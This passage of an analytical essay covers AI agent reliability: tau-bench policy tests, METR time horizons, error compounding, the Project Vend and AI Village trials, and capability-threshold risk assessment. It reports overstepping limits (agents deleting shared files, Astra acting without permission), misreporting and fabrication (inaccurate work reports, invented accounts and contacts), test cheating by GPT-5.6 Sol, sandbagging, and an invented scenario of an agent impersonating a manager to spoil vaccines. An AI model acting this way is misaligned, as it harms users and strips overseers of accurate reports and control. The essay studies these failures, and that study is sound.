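Five years later, the same researchers trained a standard neural network on a long series of small invented languages. For each language, the network was given a few examples, such as "dax" for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, and had to interpret new phrases. The meanings of the words changed each time, so memorising them didn't help. The network learned to combine words about as well as people did on the same kind of task, and made similar mistakes. It also solved the "jump" test almost perfectly, but failed when the correct output was longer than any it had practised. The result refuted the claim that neural networks can't combine words systematically, but this network had to practise the particular kind of combination it was tested on.

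Language models are trained on far more varied text, so researchers now test them on real languages that hardly appear in it. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced such a test in 2023 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia. A model receives a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and must translate new ones. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

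In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the language from its rules. They separated the book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar and found that nearly all of the benefit for translation came from the examples. The models inferred patterns from sentence pairs and made little use of the linguist's written rules. An agent that receives a ten-page policy with few examples could have the same difficulty.

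Models can do better when the task is to find the rule. Gašper Beguš and colleagues made up small languages and asked models to work out their sound patterns, so the answers could not have been in the training data. OpenAI's o1 did much better than the models without extended reasoning. In one language, it worked out that a vowel becomes breathy after certain voiced consonants, the sort of exercise linguistics students do. These results are evidence against the claim that language models only repeat patterns from existing languages. But a model that can state a rule may still fail to follow it, as the potemkin study found for concepts.

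In the example of the cloud drive, suppose the user has restored three files that the agent deleted. Two clients had access to all three, and the file names included the clients' names. The agent infers that it should keep files with client names in their file names, when the actual rule is to keep files that other people use. Both rules fit the three examples, and the agent would learn which is right only from a shared file without a client's name in its file name.

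The agent can also have the right rule and apply it badly. The instruction means that the agent may delete a file only if the file is a draft, is old and isn't shared. Suppose the agent has applied this rule correctly to single files, and then comes to a folder containing two old drafts, one of which the user has shared with an accountant. The agent checks the folder, finds that the folder itself isn't shared, and deletes it with both files inside. It should also have checked whether any of the files in the folder were shared.

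### Following a written policy

The best-known tests of whether agents follow written rules come from the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family, in which an agent works in customer service. The agent has a company policy and tools that read or change a database. Another language model plays the customer, whose goal the agent can learn only through conversation. The original 2024 version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Its successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the agent has to get the customer to do some of the work, such as changing a setting on a phone.

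Some tasks require the agent to carry out a request, and others require it to refuse a request that the policy forbids. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), success on τ²-bench requires both the right final database state and the right statements to the customer. For instance, if a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a successful agent checks the booking and declines.

Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the original tasks in 2024. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecom tasks. The best agents can now follow a policy of moderate length in an ordinary conversation, at least when the whole policy is in their context.

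Some of the older scores were misleading, though. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scored 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks, because correctly refusing a request often leaves the database unchanged, as doing nothing does. If a real agent passed 30 of the 50 airline tasks (60%), including the 19 that the do-nothing agent passed, it completed only 11 of the other 31 (35%). Refusal is still worth testing, because an agent that agrees to every request will fail those tasks, but a test should require the agent to find out why it must refuse.

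The wording of the policies has also caused problems. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in the rules or the success criteria can change whether an agent passes. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers had made more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks by spring 2026. An agent may therefore fail because it interpreted an unclear sentence differently from the person who wrote the answer key, which is a failure of comprehension only if the key's interpretation is better.

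Real employees also have to find the relevant rule before they can follow it. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a version for a bank in which the agent starts without a policy and has to search about 700 interconnected documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the leading models succeeded on about 25% of the 97 tasks. When the researchers supplied the essential documents, the best models still reached only about 40%. Shi and colleagues report that, besides having to find the rules, agents struggled to reason accurately about complicated policies. These figures are from March 2026, and the models released that autumn may do considerably better.

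A correct final database also doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. If the policy requires explicit confirmation before a return, an agent that skips this step can still leave the database correct. *CXBench* (2026) scores the process separately from the outcome, with automatic checks on whether the agent took its steps in the right order and had the authority to take them. This is essential for the many rules meant to control how an agent reaches a result.

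Even a process score doesn't show why an agent broke a rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists violating a policy and misunderstanding the customer as separate kinds of failure, but an agent can also violate a policy because it misunderstood the policy, or understand the policy and still give in to a persistent customer. The usual τ²-bench customers don't try to trick the agent, so high scores are weak evidence of how it handles customers who do. *PolicyGuide* mentions a separate benchmark, CRAFT, that tests this with hostile customers.

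### Not understanding a limit and not respecting it

On the cloud drive, the agent could understand every part of the instruction and still delete a shared file. Suppose the user has also asked it to free up ten gigabytes, and deleting every old unshared draft leaves it one gigabyte short. The agent notes in its working that a large draft is shared with the accountant, decides that the accountant has probably finished with it, and deletes it. A clearer explanation of the word "shared" would not have prevented this.

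One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask the agent, in a separate session, whether the instruction allows it to delete that file. If it says yes, it has misunderstood the limit. If it says no but deletes the file anyway during the task, it understands the limit at least well enough to state what it requires. The question must name the file, since a correct definition of "shared" proves little.

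A third possibility is that the agent understood the limit when it read it but had lost track of it 40 steps later. Researchers could repeat the task with one change at a time.

| Change | Most likely cause if the agent now keeps the shared file |
|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction just before each deletion | It had lost track of the limit |
| Explain that a file is shared if anyone else can open it | It had misunderstood the limit |
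| Remove the ten-gigabyte target | It gave the target priority over the limit |

The test would provide much better evidence than the missing file alone, but it isn't perfect. Repeating an instruction also signals that the user cares about it, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent that is unsure about the limit can ask. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to tell the model to make reasonable assumptions when it can reverse the result, but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. An agent could undo moving drafts to a recycling bin, for example, but not emptying the bin.

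An agent that understands the limit and ignores it needs different training or fewer permissions. Its training may have rewarded finishing the job more consistently than staying within limits, which is one way goal misgeneralisation can arise. The drive's software can also block the agent from deleting shared files, which protects them whether or not the agent understands the limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside training the model to behave as intended.

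In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report, adds that in some tests the model carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

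These reports describe what the model did, but not whether it understood its limits. They don't include the wording of the limits, transcripts of the tests or the number of violations. "Without asking for permission" could mean that the model ignored an instruction to ask or wrongly thought it already had permission. Inaccurate reports to the user could be deliberate deception or the result of the model losing track of its own actions. The press accounts use the word "deceptive", which suggests deliberate deception, but they don't explain how OpenAI distinguished the two.

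The best clue, reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, is that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. In the same article, Jain described the difficulty of balancing persistence against staying within the permitted scope. If training for persistence caused the problem, poor comprehension is a less likely explanation, because there is no obvious reason a more persistent model would understand permissions less well. But OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, and persistence could also have made the model less willing to stop and ask when its permissions were unclear.

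Evidence about related models doesn't settle the question. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. GPT-6 Astra had recognised the limit in those cases, but it is a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra and the tests were different. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI did release, was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope, so the problem did not affect every model in the 6.1 series equally.

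OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI is well placed to study the difference between understanding and obedience, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already treats obeying restrictions and deceiving users as separate subjects. The most useful figure OpenAI could publish for GPT-6.1 Astra is how often the model, when asked separately, correctly identified the limit it had crossed.

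## How separate weaknesses limit long autonomous work

A long task requires perception, generalisation and language comprehension repeatedly, so a weakness that rarely matters in a single step can make most attempts fail. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a similar point about systems that plan with an internal model of the physical world. Hassabis said that even if the model is right 99% of the time, its small errors can compound over many steps.

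### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Over 100 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds in about 90%. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

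Each step may need several capabilities at once. Suppose the Lisbon agent reads the screen correctly in 99.5% of steps, copes with anything unfamiliar in 99.8%, and understands its instructions in 99.9%. It would then get all three right in about 99.2% of steps.

| Change to the agent | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Perfect language comprehension | 50% |
| Perfect generalisation | 55% |
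| Perfect perception | 74% |

Perception is the main limit, although improving the other two still helps a little.

Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If d is the chance that the agent notices an error and r the chance that it then repairs it, an error survives with probability 1 − dr, and the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − dr)]ⁿ

With p = 0.99, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 76%, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. If d falls to 0.2, success falls to 44%. A low d is likely when the check relies on the same capability that failed. An agent that misread a 6 as an 8 in a date will probably do so again on a second look, so it should check the date another way, such as by reading the text of the confirmation email. For some steps, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket, r is close to zero.

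An agent's errors are rarely independent. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its steps and the errors are independent, about 37% of its 100-step bookings contain no errors. If the errors all happen on one airline's site, which accounts for one booking in 20, at least 95% of bookings contain none. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to success on whole tasks, which researchers have to measure directly.

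### Measuring whole tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known such measure. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. For some tasks METR has to use estimates instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

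S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon, where the same curve reaches 0.8, is h × 4^(−1/β). If h is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and about 17 minutes when β is 0.7. Because both horizons come from one curve, a few unexpected failures on short tasks can flatten it and shorten the 80% horizon considerably.

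METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR is interested in work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

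| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The first row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file, and the second from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours reflects a shortage of hard tasks. METR needs tasks that an agent fails to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR says only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and Cotra, who works there, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for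 shorter tasks.

METR has since begun to extend its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Abilities that a program can check were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

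Most real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few tasks penalise mistakes. The last difference matters for autonomy because it gives agents many chances to recover. Horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas such as computer use and self-driving, where METR says horizons grew exponentially too, but from different levels.

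OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, much shorter than METR's figures for the best models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The two measures use different methods for selecting tasks and judging success, so the ratio between them means little. Still, for anyone deciding how much work to delegate, results from their own tasks are a better guide than METR's headline number.

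### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then declines like radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for any success rate p, we multiply h by ln p/ln 0.5. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, this gives:

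| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.2% | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 15.2% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1.45% | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 10 seconds |

This is the formula pⁿ again, with the number of steps n proportional to the time the task takes a human. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

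The constant-failure-rate model fitted early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, which was within the margin of error. But on METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 9%. A constant failure rate would have put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Some of the difference may be noise, since both figures are uncertain, but Opus 4.5 clearly failed on more short tasks than a half-life of nearly five hours would predict.

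In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord dropped the constant hazard rate. He now thought that the longer an agent had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail in the next minute. A plausible explanation is that an agent which has got through the first hour has probably understood the problem and got its tools working.

But the same pattern appears if some tasks are harder than others, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. For example, half of all tasks could have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 20 hours, with a constant failure rate within each task.

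| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Prediction from a single half-life of 118 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 62% | 99% | 80% | 88% |
| 118 minutes | 7% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0% | 71% | 35% | 3% |

The 80% horizon is 18% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the averages alone give the false impression that agents become more reliable as they work.

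Real tasks vary in this way. Among METR tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. At OpenAI, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, higher than the 21% obtained by squaring the 46% rate for tasks half as long. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

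Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the risk of failure rises during a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, the curve could have come either from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks on which the risk rises.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If each task's failure rate is constant over time, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, provided the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the risk rises during a task, failure is more likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success.

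Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the original release, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it. A rising risk could mean that errors pile up within a task, or that the difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which.

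Retrying helps less when an agent lacks an ability than when it fails by chance. Suppose an agent can recognise success and has a 50% chance of succeeding at any two-hour task on each attempt. Three attempts raise its success rate to 87.5%. Now suppose it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third and has a 50% chance on the rest. Its success rate is still 50% with one attempt, but three attempts raise it to only 62.5%. The extra attempts don't help with the tasks the agent can't do, and those are the tasks to examine for a bottleneck.

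### The weakest link and ways around it

A weakest-link model applies the idea of a strict bottleneck to a whole project. Suppose a research project requires an agent to write the code that serves a model, launch a training run and monitor that run. If OpenAI's success rates for these tasks (25%, 35% and 79%, respectively) apply independently, the agent completes 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79 ≈ 7% of such projects. Perfect monitoring would raise this to 9%, while raising the code-writing rate to 79% would bring it to 22%.

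The alternative is substitution, which means using a tool in place of a weak capability. Structured page text can replace vision, for example, and coding agents can use files in place of memory. Each new session starts without memory of the last, so an agent may leave work half finished, or see what already exists and declare the job complete. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code handles this. A first agent creates a progress file and saves an initial version of the code. Later sessions read the file, do a little more work and update it, so the project can continue for days.

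But the agent then has to spend time reading and writing notes, and details get lost in summaries. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving a particular detail, such as the user's request for a refundable fare, the chance that the detail survives 20 handovers is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. Copying the user's instructions word for word into every session avoids most of this loss.

Substitution seems to describe memory and reading web pages better, because there is often a second way to get the same information. The large effect of changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores also fits this model. The weakest-link model fits steps that can be done in only one way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, note that a missing observation or a failed tool call could derail an early agent's entire run if the agent didn't recover. Long tasks, which the UK institute lists as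 a separate gap, may therefore require only fewer errors and better recovery, rather than a special ability.

### Field trials

The unprofitable vending trial that the UK institute cited was Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with the evaluation company Andon Labs. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting a staff discount, it said it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days.

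In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost, and a second agent acted as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything, and less to the chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment. Because the model and the tools both changed, it's unclear how much each contributed. The agents were still easy to manipulate. When Anthropic put a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

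The AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and goals that last for weeks. In 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. During the planning, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents spent hours looking for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro often blamed faulty software for problems that its own misplaced clicks had caused. Some websites stopped the agents with tests designed to keep bots out.

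In 2026, Meta trialled Muse, an agent that rings businesses to make appointments, check stock or get quotes. An insurance company repeatedly hung up once it realised that the caller was an AI, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and Shivam summarises. Meta then let half of its employees pass requests to human callers, who reportedly succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in tests. Calls made by AI alone succeeded less often, but the report gives no figure.

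| Reported failure | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shop sells cubes at a loss | It didn't look up the cost; a tool for this came later | Fairly high |
| Shop brings back discounts it had decided to end | It lost track of the decision, or put pleasing customers first | Low |
| Shop invents a payment account; o3 invents a contact list | Fabrication, which fits none of the three capabilities well | Fairly high |
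| Gemini blames the software for its own clicks | Perception, then failure to recognise its own error | Moderate |
| Websites block agents | The environment | High |
| Insurer hangs up on Muse | Another party's refusal | High |

Few of these failures result from weak perception, generalisation or language comprehension alone. The shop agent, for example, understood the argument against discounts well enough to agree with it. Better comprehension would not help Muse keep an insurer on the phone if the company refuses to speak to machines.

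The high success rate of Meta's human callers shows that most of the requests were possible. It doesn't show how many of the AI's failures were due to refusals, because people are also better at answering unexpected questions. Meta could find out by having a person read the AI's side of a call word for word. If those calls succeeded as often as the human callers' own, the AI's choice of words didn't cause its failures.

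Human help can also make a product look more autonomous than it is. In 2019, people started about a quarter of the calls from Google's telephone system Duplex and had to step in on 15% of the others. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15), although most customers would have thought of Duplex as an AI.

### Assigning causes from transcripts

An agent's transcript records what it observed, wrote and did. To analyse failures, researchers usually agree on a list of causes, read the transcripts of failed runs, find the first mistake in each that the agent never corrected, and assign it to one of the causes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, sorted a sample of failed runs in this way. When there are thousands of runs, a language model often labels them first and people check some of the labels.

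Two readers should label the same runs independently, and the measure of their agreement should correct for chance. Suppose they agree on 70 of 100 runs and would have agreed on 40 by chance, given how often each uses each label. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, because the same misleading explanation in the agent's written reasoning may have influenced both readers.

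It can be difficult to decide whether a run failed. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Each one could count as a success, a failure to do the task or a failure to respect limits, and a reader would infer a different bottleneck from each label.

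The diagnosis also depends on which mistake is counted as the first uncorrected one. Suppose the Lisbon agent misreads June as July, receives a confirmation email with the wrong month, and doesn't notice. A reader could correctly blame perception for the first mistake or checking for the failure to recover, because fixing either would have saved the booking.

Replaying the run gives stronger evidence. A developer can restore the browser to the moment before the suspected mistake, correct it, and let the agent continue 20 times. If the agent succeeds in 15 of those runs, compared with 2 of 20 without the correction, the mistake clearly mattered. If it succeeds in only 3, something later in the task was also stopping it. This works on a test copy of a booking site, where every attempt can start from the same state. It is much harder in a shop or on a call to an insurer, because people remember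 the first attempt and may respond differently to the second.

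## How capability findings become judgements of risk

A developer who knows where an agent fails can decide what work to give it. People who assess catastrophic risk use the same findings to judge whether the agent could do serious damage. That judgement requires several assumptions that a capability test can't supply.

### From a harm to a safeguard

An invented example shows the steps. An assessor wants to know whether an AI agent could ruin the vaccines in a refrigerated warehouse, and works backwards from the harm:

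1. The assessor describes the harm: the warehouse warms up and the vaccines spoil.
2. The assessor lists the steps that lead to it. Someone or something must reach the cooling system, turn it down and keep staff from noticing for several hours.
3. Each step needs certain capabilities. To turn down the cooling through its control software, an agent has to understand the menus and adapt to a product it has never used.
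4. The assessor tests those capabilities, for instance on a copy of the software.
5. The assessor turns the results into a rating by comparing them with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's or regulator's policy requires stronger safeguards.
6. The rating determines the safeguard, such as a rule that a person must approve any change of more than two degrees.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies similar reasoning to much larger harms. It separates the initial failure, its spread, people's failure to intervene and the failure to recover, and argues that each transition needs its own evidence. For example, we can't infer from an agent's skill with the control software whether hospitals could replace the vaccines in time.

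### The inability argument

The inability argument uses the same chain to reach a reassuring conclusion: the system lacks a capability that the harm requires, so it can't cause the harm. Its great attraction is that nobody has to know what the system is trying to do. If the agent really can't turn down the cooling, the vaccines are safe from it even if its goals are terrible. But the argument works only under three conditions:

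- every route to the harm requires the missing capability;
- the test has found the most that the system can do;
- no tool or person supplies what is missing.

The warehouse example shows why the first condition is hard to meet. On the physical route, a robot enters the building, finds the cooling unit and switches it off. On the digital route, the agent gets into the control software from outside, finds the temperature setting and changes it without triggering an alarm. Suppose the agent tries each route once, the steps are independent, and only the robot's first two steps depend on physical perception.

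| Agent's physical perception | Physical route | Digital route | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% | 20% |
| Weak | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Good | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5% | 20% | 52.4% |

The finding is useful because the risk with weak perception is less than half the risk with good perception. But even an agent with no physical perception has a 20% chance of ruining the vaccines. In general, the argument holds only if every route requires at least one capability that the system lacks.

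The assessor can only check the routes on the list. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, argues from that week's news about cryptography that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, so a fixed list of what it will do is a bad premise. This is a good objection to claims that a harm is impossible, but a weaker one to narrower claims, such as that a particular robot can't get through a particular door.

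A person can also supply what the agent lacks. The agent could email the night caretaker, pose as the facilities manager and ask the caretaker to switch off the cooling unit for maintenance. The caretaker's eyes and hands would then replace the robot's. In deliberate misuse, the person helps willingly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes misuse as AI removing bottlenecks for people, so that one motivated person might accomplish what used to take a team of experts. Because the person and the AI each make up for what the other lacks, the inability argument is much weaker for misuse than for an agent acting alone.

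### Why a failed test proves little

A single success proves that a system has an ability, but repeated failure can't rule the ability out. If an agent fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time. Even a 5% success rate is worrying if the agent can fail without consequences and try again. Over 50 independent attempts, it would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

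Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They say current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, partly because results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and instructions that testers provide. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depended on the harness.

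Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of that model. In some experiments the model did badly because it wasted time, and he points out that no smart user would let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study without stepping in. He argues that the result that matters is the one such a user could get. He is right about misuse, but an agent acting alone has no user to step in, so the unassisted result may be the relevant one. The same experiment can therefore underestimate the risk of misuse and measure the risk from autonomous agents fairly well.

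A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that models can do this subtly when told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models reasoning about deliberate underperformance and found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it.

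### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

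OpenAI gave up its inability argument in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still in development. The evidence that Astra lacked the capability was no longer good enough, but OpenAI did not claim that Astra had it. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had started treating a model as High only in February.

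The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws could have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

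OpenAI had to extrapolate from its examples to the wording of the threshold, because a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and an assessment led by experts may involve some human guidance. The extrapolation seems reasonable, since an agent that can succeed in two of the most heavily defended kinds of software can probably succeed elsewhere. It is also cautious, because wrongly treating the threshold as met would impose some unnecessary restrictions, while wrongly treating it as unmet could release the capability without protection.

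Once a model has crossed the threshold, its developer can't rely on the model being unable to cause harm and needs safeguards against two dangers. OpenAI lists these as people using the model to attack others and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it didn't refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. To deal with unauthorised actions, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task.

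Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate users' ordinary work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. The Critical rating determined the conditions of the model's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the designation and repeated the rating.

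### Weapons and AI research

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for the production of known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, partly because Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

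*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic again placed its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 and the research threshold. Mowshowitz disputes the research finding and cites METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

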